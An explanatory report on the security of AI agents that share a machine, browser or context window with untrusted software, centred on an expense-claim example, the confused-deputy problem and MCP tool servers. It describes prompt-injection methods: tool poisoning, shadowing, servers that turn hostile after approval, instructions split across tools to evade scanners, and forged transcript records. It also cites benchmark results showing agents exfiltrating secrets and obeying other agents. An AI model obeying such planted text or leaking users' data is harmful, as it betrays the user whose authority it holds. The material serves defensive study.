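# AI Agents That Share Their Environment with Untrusted Software

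## What does an AI agent share with the other software around it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, together with the host program that runs it. An agent can use its tools to search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or fill in a web form. The host program connects the tools, holds the passwords and access keys they need, and carries out the model's requests. Developers often call it the harness, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* does.

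An AI agent usually runs alongside other software, such as tool servers, plug-ins, browser extensions and ordinary applications, many of them written by strangers. Software is co-resident with the agent if it shares the agent's browser, user account, screen, machine or context window, which is the text and images the model reads at each step. What a hostile program can do to an agent depends largely on which of these they share.

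### An expense claim on a work laptop

Suppose an employee asks an agent on a work laptop to file an expense claim for a hotel stay. The receipt is in the employee's mailbox and lists the amount in euros, but the company pays in dollars. The agent finds the receipt through a mail connector that the company supplies and trusts. It converts the amount with a currency tool that the employee downloaded from a developer nobody at the company knows. It then fills in the form on the company's expense site in the browser, and the employee approves the claim.

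The mail connector and the currency tool both connect to the host program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a host program connect to tool servers and get a list of the tools they offer. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data this way. It can be a local process or a remote service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). In this example, the mail connector runs on the mail provider's computers and the currency tool's server runs on the laptop.

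Two more programs are running that have no part in the claim. One is a note-taking browser extension, which is third-party code installed in the browser with permission to read or change web pages or traffic. The other is a background app, such as one that changes the wallpaper.

The agent might also load a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task. The company could write one that explains its travel rules. Agent Skills describes an open standard in which an agent reads only each skill's name and description when it starts, reads the full instructions once a task seems to match, and opens bundled files or runs bundled scripts as needed. A skill can therefore add both text that the model reads and code that the laptop runs. For that reason, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* recommends installing skills only from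 trusted sources.

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The expense agent would follow much the same cycle.

The host program first assembles the context window. Codex starts with a description of every tool, including those from MCP servers. It then adds general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing preferences and a few facts about the computer. The user's request comes last. In the expense agent's window, the currency developer's description of the currency tool therefore comes before anything the employee typed.

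The model reads all of this and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. Here it requests a mail search for the hotel's name. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host program sends the request to the mail connector under the employee's account, appends the returned receipt to the context window, and calls the model again. The model then requests a currency conversion, which the host program also runs, and the process repeats until the model makes no more requests.

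Old material stays in the window as the agent works. In Codex, Bolin explains, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, partly because this lets the provider reuse earlier computation. The text of the receipt is therefore still there when the model calls the currency tool, and the tool's reply is still there when the model fills in the form. When the window grows too long, the host program replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn that text planted by an attacker can survive compaction and influence what the agent does later.

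Other software can therefore affect the agent in two ways. It can interfere with the machine where the host program runs tool calls, or it can supply some of the text the model uses to decide which tool calls to request.

### Sharing a machine

Programs on one computer share its files, network connection, screen, memory and often the user's stored credentials. Operating systems have rules for this sharing because the problem dates back to timesharing, which let many people use one computer at once. Each running program, called a process, has its own region of memory that other processes cannot ordinarily read. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a script that runs several programs one after another. Each program can pass results to the next through a file or a pipe (a channel that feeds one program's output into another), but none can read another's memory, so if one handles secret data,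 the others do not see it.

A process's privileges determine which files it may open, which devices it may use and which system functions it may call. It must request nearly all of these from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which identifies the process and the user account it runs under. A sandbox is a restricted environment that uses the same kernel checks to further limit which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach.

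How much this protects the expense agent depends on the system. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) point out in *IsolateGPT* that applications on traditional desktop systems run with the user's full privileges, whereas phones and later desktop systems also isolate applications from one another. On a laptop with a traditional system, the wallpaper app can open any document that the employee can. So can the currency server, unless somebody has sandboxed it, and the host program's own sandbox may not cover it. Codex, for instance, applies its sandbox only to its built-in shell tool. Bolin states that tools from MCP servers fall outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

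These rules have gaps, but they apply to things the operating system can identify. A file has an owner, and a request to open it comes from a particular process. If the company wants to keep the wallpaper app out of the receipts folder, it can enforce that rule when the app tries to open a file there.

### Sharing a context window

The context window has no such place. The operating system treats the window as a block of data that belongs to the host program. When the currency server returns its answer, the host program receives a message on a channel it opened, copies the text into its own memory and sends the full context to the model. Each operation is permitted, and no process touches another's memory. The kernel keeps no record of which sentences came from the employee, the hotel or the currency developer.

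Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host program keeps the full history and gives each server only what it needs. But the host also gathers the tools of all connected servers into a single list for the model and puts their results into a single conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the protocol does not dictate how applications use their models or manage the context they receive. The model therefore reads what both the currency server and the mail connector send, even though the currency server cannot read the mail connector's messages directly.

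Labels help somewhat. Codex attaches a role to each item in the prompt to indicate how much weight the model should give it, with the system's instructions ranked above the user's. But the labels are part of the model's input, and they work only if the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the general point that training models to put instructions above data, or marking the data for them, adds a distinction that isn't built into the technology.

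Processors run the kernel at their most privileged level, ring 0, and ordinary programs at a lower one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent has no such lower level for material it does not trust. The request, the tool results and any downloaded skills all go into one model, and its output runs with the user's full authority. The comparison is loose, since an agent normally has the user's powers and not the kernel's, but it explains why putting a sandbox around the whole agent does not solve this problem. The sandbox limits what the agent can do without separating trusted from untrusted material inside it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context.

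Programs that share a context window can interfere with each other even when none is malicious. Wu and colleagues imagine a user with one app for writing fiction, which tells the model to be imaginative, and another for checking medical symptoms, which tells it to be objective. Because both instructions are in the same context, the model may apply either one to the wrong task.

When someone intends harm, the attack is usually called prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The text need not look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion con artists use on people.

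A host program cannot simply tell the model to ignore every outside instruction, because agents depend on such instructions. A tool's description is meant to change what the model does, or the model could not use the tool. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that must summarise a problem report, finds that the report depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They compare it with a browser loading third-party code, a hard problem that browsers handle by tracking where the code came from and confining it. For an agent, the origin of an instruction is difficult to establish, and confinement is at best probabilistic.

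The programs in the expense example differ in how they reach the agent:

| Program | Where it runs | What it can put in the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Mail provider's computers | Tool descriptions, text of messages |
| Currency server | Its own process on the laptop | Tool description, conversion results |
| Note-taking extension | The browser | Changes to any page the agent reads |
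| Wallpaper app | Its own process on the laptop | Nothing, unless the agent reads a file or a screen it has altered |

The company trusts the mail connector, but anyone can send the employee a message, and the connector will deliver the message's text to the model.

### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is much older than language models. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with authority that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy, a systems architect, whose paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

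Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, where Tymshare had given it special permission to write. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

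The bug is hard to find because the compiler wrote the output where the customer asked, and the operating system enforced its rules correctly. Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check the file name, since a customer might have good reason to write to another directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive file. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority "stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

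Hardy recommends using capabilities, each of which both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not direct the compiler's output there.

The expense agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the employee's authority over the mailbox and the expense site, and it reads text from a currency developer who has no authority over either. For this reason, Li and colleagues call prompt injection a confused deputy in the original sense, and NCSC calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The model's case is worse in one respect, because a model may lose track of who asked for what. Hardy's compiler never mixed up the two file names, since one was built into it and the other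 came from the customer. It only lacked a way to tell the operating system whose permission applied to each.

### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so it changes with the claim. If the claim is that the amount on the expense form equals the receipt at that day's exchange rate, the currency server belongs to the trusted computing base, because a false rate would make the amount wrong even if everything else worked. The server does not belong to it if the claim is that the currency developer never learns what is in the employee's mail, because the server is the program that must not receive that information. For this second claim, the trusted computing base still includes the kernel and the host program, and it includes the model if the model alone decides what text goes into a conversion request.

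Including the model in this part of the system is awkward because security engineers want that part to be small and to behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a base.

The false exchange rate also shows that prompt injection doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The rate is not an instruction, but it can cause even a model that reasons perfectly to file the wrong claim. Environmental integrity is the broader condition that an agent's inputs, tools, actions, approvals and records are what they appear to be. For the expense claim, this means that the receipt is the one the hotel sent, the currency tool is the one the employee chose, the expense site receives the form as the agent filled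 it in, the employee approves the same figure that the company will pay, and the log lists what the agent actually did.

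## Who are the attackers, and what access do they start with?

Attackers can start from roughly five positions, described below from weakest to strongest. A stranger who can only email the employee has far less access than an administrator who controls the laptop, but either might get a false expense claim filed.

### Five starting positions

A text supplier can only write text that ends up in the agent's context window. Email senders, web page owners and developers of remote tools are all text suppliers. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that include an agent. "Indirect" means that the agent comes across the planted text itself, for instance in a product review. An attacker who writes a malicious skill can also start with only this access. In the threat model of *Can Agents Trust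 Their Skills?* (2026), the attacker controls only the skill's content, and the host program works properly. The attacker needs no extra privileges because the agent's existing authority is enough.

A browser extension can alter content from sites the user trusts if its permissions cover those sites, whereas an attacker who only supplies text can alter only what they wrote.

A confined app runs on the same machine as the agent, but the operating system keeps it out of the agent's files and memory, usually with a sandbox or a separate user account. The two may still share a screen or a folder. How well the confinement works depends on the platform. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, relies on the hardware and the operating system to keep processes apart. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, a program the user starts can run its own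 code inside another program at the same privilege level. An app may therefore have much more access than it seems to.

Same-user code, such as malware inside a downloaded package, has all the rights of the employee's account. The wallpaper app does too, unless the system confines it.

The strongest attackers control a layer below the agent, such as the kernel, the company's device-management software or the cloud machine the agent runs on. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* notes that an administrator of a fully managed computer can in effect view and change anything on it.

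One program can have two kinds of access at once. The currency server supplies text to the model and, unless it is sandboxed, also runs under the same user account as the agent.

### Other agents

Another agent can hold any of these positions, depending on what its host program lets it do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which a third-party search agent cannot use the tool that unlocks the front door. The search agent messages every other agent asking for the door to be unlocked. Although it supplies only text, the agent in charge of the lock complies and so becomes a confused deputy.

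Attackers can more easily pass off their messages as the user's when the host program doesn't record who wrote each message. GitLab published an advisory about such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw stored messages from other agent sessions under the user's role without recording their source, so a model could mistake them for the user's instructions.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that, by default, any agent with tools and no sandbox can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, the program that runs them. It can therefore read other users' transcripts. OpenClaw does not count this as a vulnerability, because it intends each gateway for one person or for a team whose members trust each other. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, can be even more powerful. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents in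 three widely used coding agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a misled sub-agent with command-line access has the same access as code running under the same user account.

### What each position can reach

An attacker may want to change what the agent is trying to do, what it sees or what it leaves on record. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, define a set of properties that separate these kinds of damage:

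- Goal integrity: the agent pursues the objective that it was authorised to pursue.
- State and knowledge integrity: nobody has made unauthorised changes to its observations, memory or retrieved knowledge.
- Action and authorisation integrity: its actions stay within the authority it was given.
- Interaction and trust integrity: it treats each message according to who sent it and what authority the sender has.
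- Oversight and accountability: supervisors can see important actions, trace them to their source and stop them.

The table below shows which channels an attacker might use to violate each of these properties. It assumes an ordinary machine with no special defences and no undiscovered flaws. "Via the model" means the attacker succeeds only if the model acts on the planted text.

| Channel (property at stake) | Text supplier | Browser extension | Confined app | Same-user code | Layer below |
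|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (goal integrity) | Adds text that the model may obey | Reads and alters those typed into a web page | None | Reads and alters | Reads and alters |
| Observations (state and knowledge integrity) | Alters its own text | Reads and alters pages it has permission for | Alters shared files and part of the screen | Reads and alters | Reads and alters |
| Tools (interaction and trust integrity) | Alters its own tool's description and results | Alters web-based tools | None | Alters local tools and calls to remote ones | Alters local tools and calls to remote ones |
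| Actions (action and authorisation integrity) | Via the model | Reads and alters web forms and requests | Only by misleading an agent that works from the screen | Reads and alters | Reads and alters |
| Memory and settings (state and knowledge integrity) | Via the model | Only those kept in a web page | None | Reads and alters | Reads and alters |
| Approvals (oversight and accountability) | Via the model | Alters those shown in a web page | Only by changing what the user sees | Alters | Alters |
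| Logs (oversight and accountability) | Via the model | Only those shown in a web page | None | Reads and alters local copies | Reads and alters local copies |

An attacker who supplies only text can do more than the first column might suggest. OSV's *OpenClaw* advisory describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.20 that let a model under prompt injection save changes to settings that only the owner should control, including the sandbox policy and the list of MCP servers. If the model had access to a tool meant for the owner, the attacker could have weakened the agent's protection for later sessions.

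Approvals and logs have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that a language model acting as a permission monitor received text that the agent controlled, so whatever misled the agent could also reach the monitor. Agents also write their own audit logs, as Li and colleagues point out, so those logs are weak evidence about an attack on the agent.

### How threat lists divide the same ground

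Most published lists of threats don't sort attacks by the attacker's starting position. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and identified 32 families of threat. They label each family by the part of the agent it affects, the boundary it crosses, the properties it violates and the kinds of agent system on which researchers have tested it. A family can have several labels, since a single malicious document may mislead the model, stay in its memory and cause an unauthorised action days later.

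Researchers have tested the text supplier's column of the table far more thoroughly than the others. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. Most of these dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools, and 16 of the 22 tested single agents. Few covered human oversight or attacks that persist across sessions.

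For MCP, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, list 38 threats and group them mainly by the kind of remedy they need:

- Six involve misleading tool descriptions, names or content, and call for checking and cleaning that material.
- Six involve prompt injection or other breaks in the boundary between data and commands, and call for isolating what the agent fetches.
- Twelve involve identity, trust and the supply chain, and call mostly for signatures and authentication.
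- Eight involve excessive permissions, weak approvals or an agent drifting from its goal, and call for rules enforced while the agent runs.
- Six involve leaked data, wasted resources or missing records, and call for monitoring and quotas.

This arrangement is useful to someone choosing defences, but it groups very different attackers together. The group on identity and trust includes both a stranger who publishes a fake server and a local process that tampers with messages between the host program and a genuine server. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) sorts 23 attack types into seven categories and does name an attacker for each type. The attacker is always a tool developer, an outsider or an MCP server, never another program on the user's machine or the machine's operator, so the list covers little of the right-hand side of the table.

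### The "already compromised" objection

Many security engineers would say there is no need to list attackers whose code already runs as the user. That code can read the user's files, record passwords and replace programs, so the attacker has won whether or not the machine has an agent on it.

Chromium takes this position on browsers. Its FAQ excludes attacks by anyone who can log in as the user or run software with the user's privileges, because "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense." It also excludes attacks on infected machines, even when the attacker is remote. Malicious extensions installed by local malware are excluded too, unless the malware can install them without direct access to the user's browser profile. Microsoft takes a similar view of Edge and describes the encryption of stored passwords as a deterrent rather than a firm security boundary.

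Agent developers have adopted this reasoning. OpenClaw's documentation tells readers to treat anyone who can modify its settings on the host machine as a trusted operator. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, according to *Skipping the lock* by Silverfort, which sells identity-security products. Silverfort had reported to Anthropic that any process running as the user on a Mac could read the login credentials of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without a password prompt. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope after 19 minutes, on the grounds that processes under the same user account are fully trusted.

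The objection claims that a program cannot defend itself against such an attacker and that the agent gives the attacker nothing new. The first claim has much better evidence than the second.

### What an agent can add

An agent may have rights that the attacker lacks, even when both run under the same user account. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) explains that on a Mac, the user grants each app access to protected folders separately, and the system should block a process that lacks this consent. Malware running as the user may therefore be unable to open a folder that the agent's app can open. This difference disappears if the malware also starts from an approved app, because commands run in Terminal, for example, use Terminal's permissions.

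Attackers who start with less access have more to gain from taking over an agent. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel that could have let an extension with basic permissions take over the panel, use the camera and microphone, and read local files. Google fixed the flaw in January 2026.

An agent can also act on other machines and accounts. The credentials in Silverfort's report included those for connected MCP servers, which might control a company's source code or internal documents. A thief could use these credentials from another computer. OpenClaw can pair a gateway with other devices and run commands on them, so control of one machine may bring control of several. Ordinary malware steals credentials too. *User Profiles* (2025) cites malicious packages that had complete power over a victim's machine and still targeted the browser's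 saved passwords and session cookies. Those thefts show that control of the laptop is often only a step towards accounts elsewhere. An agent connected to a dozen services exposes more of those accounts at once.

The third addition is a way to hide hostile activity. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, and all three accepted a forged record in the transcript as a message from the user when they resumed a saved session. Someone who later read that transcript would see the attacker's request attributed to the user. Li and colleagues tested whether the agents would load the record, but did not measure how often an attack based on it would work. Hostile activity through an agent is also likely to attract less notice than the same activity by an unfamiliar program, because an agent normally opens many files and contacts many services.

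In August 2025, malware tried to use agents this way after attackers compromised Nx, a software package for developers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the malicious code looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents on each machine and tried to use them to help find sensitive files, running them in modes that skip permission prompts or need no user present. The agents themselves had not been compromised. The attack also published stolen credentials in repositories under the victims' own accounts. The code was already searching the machine and collecting credentials by itself, and the account does not establish how much the agents added, which weakens the attack as evidence for the reply.

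### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for the layer below the host program. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the kernel or the cloud host can read the agent's memory and change its records, and no setting in the host program can prevent this. Confidential computing uses special hardware that can limit this power.

For same-user code, the objection holds for most of what is on the laptop, but not for the accounts and devices the agent can reach from it. Limiting the agent's credentials reduces the damage to those accounts and devices even if the laptop is compromised. Local defences can sometimes help too. Silverfort found that Claude Desktop, another Anthropic program, did make macOS ask for a password before another process could read its stored key. Anthropic kept its classification of the Claude Code report but said it was tracking a tighter access rule as a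 hardening measure.

The objection fails for a confined app, because the operating system is supposed to keep such an app away from the user's other programs. Where Windows lets one program run code inside another, the app counts as same-user code, and the answer for same-user code applies instead. The objection also fails for extensions, because an extension that gains the agent's access to files or the microphone did not have that access before.

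Text suppliers have no code on the machine, yet vendors sometimes exclude them too. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run code on the user's computer. Anthropic told the researchers that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model." OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Chromium excludes local attackers, but it asks researchers to report web content that causes Chrome's AI features to leak information or take unintended actions, and says it may treat these cases as security issues.

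## How can one connected tool server influence the others?

An MCP server can influence how an agent uses every other connected server, even if the servers are not directly linked to each other, because the host program shows all their tool descriptions to the same model.

### From connection to context window

The host program creates a client for each server, a component that communicates only with that server. The client requests a list of the server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts, and may have annotations about how the tool behaves. The server's developer writes all of this. The host program then adds the lists from all the servers to the context window.

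At that point the employee has not typed a request, and the agent has not called a tool. Approval prompts usually appear later, when the model tries to call one. By then the model has read the currency tool's description, which may have affected its choice of tool and arguments.

The security firm Trail of Bits named this problem "line jumping" in April 2025. The firm's *Jumping the line* describes a test in which a tool's description contained a harmful instruction about how to run commands. Claude Desktop and the other applications tested followed this instruction when they used other tools, which showed that a tool can do harm even if it is never called.

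Separate connections prevent the currency server from reading the mail connector's traffic, logging in to the mail provider or calling the mail connector's tools. But the model can use both servers, so it can do these things on the currency server's behalf. It might search the mailbox and include what it finds in the arguments of a currency conversion. The currency developer would then receive the mail, even though each message travelled over the correct connection.

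Reviewing a server's own permissions therefore reveals little about the harm it could do. The currency server needs only enough network access to fetch exchange rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a malicious component doesn't need access to files or email if it can get the model to use tools that have it. The paper concludes that isolation has to cover each capability and data flow, not just each installed server.

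### Poisoned descriptions and hostile results

Invariant Labs, another security company, also published an early account in April 2025 and introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks in which a server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Users may never notice these instructions because many host programs show only part of the description. Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that led an agent to read configuration files and SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and pass them on in an apparently harmless tool argument.

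Shadowing is tool poisoning aimed at another server's tool. In Invariant Labs' example, a hostile server changed how the agent used a trusted email server, so messages went to the attacker. The email server worked correctly, and the request it received was valid and came from a host program that had permission to send mail.

A server can also work as described until the user approves it and then change, which security researchers often call a "rug pull". It may send a new tool description, or keep the old one and change what the tool does.

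Hostile tool results reach the model only after it calls the tool. A result can contain instructions, as in other kinds of prompt injection, or false data such as a wrong exchange rate.

| Attack | Where the hostile material is | When it can take effect | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description | As soon as the model reads the tool list | Approval of calls to that tool |
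| Shadowing | A description from a different server | When the agent uses the trusted tool | A review of the trusted server |
| Change after approval | A new description or new behaviour | Any time after the review | A single review at installation |
| Hostile results | The tool's reply | After a call | A review of descriptions |

These attacks can overlap. A server might, for example, add a shadowing instruction months after the user approved it.

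Shadowing is particularly hard to contain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare restrictions on an agent that has read an untrusted description. Cutting off the server that supplied the description does not stop shadowing, because the harmful message goes through the trusted mail server. The proofs simplify the attack by treating each recipient as a separate tool. Revoking every tool except the one that sends mail to the user's chosen recipient would block the redirected message. But the agent reads the descriptions first, so this restriction would apply from the start of the session and leave the agent able to do almost nothing else.

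Malicious behaviour in a shared context can also spread into new software. *MCPXKIT* (2025) found that agents with a malicious tool in their context sometimes copied its behaviour into a new tool, even though nobody had asked for anything malicious. The paper attributes this to the model learning from examples in its context, combined with MCP's lack of context isolation.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

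In the first large measurement, *MCPTox* (August 2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues took 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 malicious test cases. In each case, the model saw one server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool, as if the host program had connected to a trusted server and a hostile one. The model then received a harmless request from the user.

Some poisoned descriptions imitated a useful tool and directed the model to a more powerful one. Others set a rule for the model to follow when it did something related, or changed the arguments of a legitimate call. The attack succeeded only if the model requested a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action. The poisoned tool never ran, so restricting only that tool's permissions would not have helped.

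Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%). Models almost never identified an attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in less than 3% of its valid responses. Most unsuccessful attacks therefore failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted text or trying to call the poisoned tool directly.

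Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions that older tests had placed in tool results and moved them to tool descriptions. Almost none worked there. A model that does well on tests of hostile results may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned descriptions, so developers need to test the two separately.

MCPTox is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are more than a year old. It also recorded only the tool calls that models requested, without the approval prompts and other defences that a host program might add. Its rates come from a standard setup, and a real product could do better or worse.

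### Servers that turn hostile after earning trust

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, August 2026) tests what happens when an approved server starts to return hostile results. The server returns correct results for a number of calls, then begins to alter or withhold data while its descriptions and permissions stay the same. Reviewers examining it at installation would find nothing wrong. The paper cites a real case in which an email server package was harmless for fifteen versions before an update began copying users' messages.

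The benchmark has 360 tasks in financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repository management. Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran six models on them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. They counted only sessions in which the agent received a hostile result, and scored an attack as successful if the final answer adopted the server's false version. They counted an agent that pointed out the manipulation as having resisted it.

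The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of those sessions on average, but the rate depended on the attacker's goal. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company, place or repository, about 91% of attacks succeeded. One-step attempts to obtain secrets such as access keys succeeded in 5% to 11% of sessions, depending on the model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to resist suspicious instructions in tool results, but not to doubt the data.

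Sensitive information could still leak, however. Some servers removed the notes that tell an agent what to redact or how to handle private data, and the agent then passed the data on. These attacks succeeded in more than 90% of sessions on average. Because the servers only removed notes, the agent had no hostile instruction to refuse.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high success rates to the trust built up while the server returns accurate data. The experiment does not establish this, because they give no results for a server that returns false data from its first reply. An agent with only one source of exchange rates has little chance of spotting a plausible false rate, however long it has used the source. The tasks also involve only one server and are mostly lookups, so the results do not measure how false data from one server affects actions through another.

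Their defence, SHIELD, learns what a server's replies look like during the honest period and blocks later replies that differ too much. It reduced the average attack success rate to 42.7%. SHIELD works best when an attack leaves a visible trace, such as a missing field or an unusual number. It reduced attack success from 70.6% to 26.8% on browsing tasks, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% on repository tasks, where replies are large and varied. It cannot recover data that a server withholds, and an attacker who changes the data slowly enough might stay below its thresholds.

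Many security guides recommend pinning, in which the host program stores a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and asks for approval again if the definition changes. Pinning can catch a changed description, but not a server that keeps its description and changes its results, as in TrustShiftProbe, or a tool that was already hostile when it was approved. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested tools with both signatures and pinning, and the tools still disclosed protected data in 108 of 153 runs. In six other runs, the agent itself forwarded the data.

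### Instructions split across several tools

A reviewer who reads tool descriptions one at a time may miss an instruction that is split across several of them. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, June 2026) split a hidden instruction this way, and each description looked harmless by itself. The instruction took effect only after a later server update. The paper reports an average success rate above 90% across four scenarios, with several mainstream models and two MCP host programs. The split instructions were also much better than earlier single-tool attacks at evading detectors that examine tool descriptions.

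A set of tools can be unsafe even if each tool passes inspection, because the agent reads all the descriptions together. A reviewer would have to read them together too, and repeat the review after each update.

Automated scanners have trouble even with single descriptions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, detects poisoned descriptions by matching patterns such as orders to hide actions from the user. It adds exceptions so that harmless warnings about malicious instructions are not flagged. The paper acknowledges that these exceptions reduce false alarms but do not enable the scanner to interpret what a description means. Such a scanner can find careless attacks, but it gives much weaker assurance about a description that contains no suspicious phrase, and it has little to detect when the instruction is split into pieces.

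### Are more capable models easier to misdirect?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning because they are better at following instructions. This is plausible, since a weak model may fail to carry out a complicated malicious request for the same reason it fails at complicated legitimate ones.

However, their scoring makes this effect look larger. If a poisoned description misled a model into calling the poisoned tool, the researchers counted the attack as failed, so a weaker model could be deceived but appear resistant. The models with the highest rates also do not fit the claim well. Phi-4, o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were all small models by the standards of their time, and GPT-4o-mini, at 61.8%, was a cheaper version of a stronger model.

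TrustShiftProbe's results on newer models show no clear relation with capability either. The table gives success rates without SHIELD.

| Model | All attacks | Obtaining secrets in one step | Obtaining secrets over many calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 8.6% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.8% | 11.4% | 26.3% |
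| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 8.6% | 32.5% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, and better than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Qwen3.5 Flash, a lightweight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 overall. The last column varies most, and Claude's 54.8% is a clear exception to the researchers' finding that attempts to steal secrets generally fail. Each figure in the last two columns is based on at most 40 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

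Greater capability could help a model recognise a suspicious instruction, but probably not a plausible false figure from its only source. MCPTox, ShareLock and TrustShiftProbe predate the models released in autumn 2026, and their results may not apply to those models.

### What the specification requires

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires servers to check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools and clean up their outputs. These rules help with careless servers, but a hostile server can ignore them, so protection against it depends on the host program.

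Most of the rules for host programs are recommendations. A host program should let a person refuse tool calls, make clear which tools the model can see, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It should also show the user a call's arguments before sending them, so the user can notice data going to the wrong place. Trail of Bits doubts that these checks are reliable, because many coding tools let users turn on automatic approval and people often use an agent for work they are not expert enough to judge.

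A host program must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) explains that annotations are only hints about matters such as whether a tool changes anything or can destroy data. A hostile server can label a destructive tool as read-only. If the host program skips confirmation for read-only tools, the user then loses the chance to object.

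The specification also says that if two servers offer tools with the same name, such as "search", the host program should distinguish them, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. It should not rely on the name a server gives itself, because two servers may choose the same one. This helps the host program send a call to the right server, but it does not stop one tool's description from containing instructions about the other.

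A server's tool list may change over time. Since July 2026, a server must not give different lists to different connections, although it may still vary the list according to the user's permissions. A security scanner with different permissions may therefore see different tools than the employee's agent does. Servers that support change notices should notify subscribed host programs when the list changes. A host program that relies only on these notices trusts a possibly hostile server to report its own changes. The rules on change notices do not require the host program to ask the user for approval again after a change.

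### What the authentication revisions fixed

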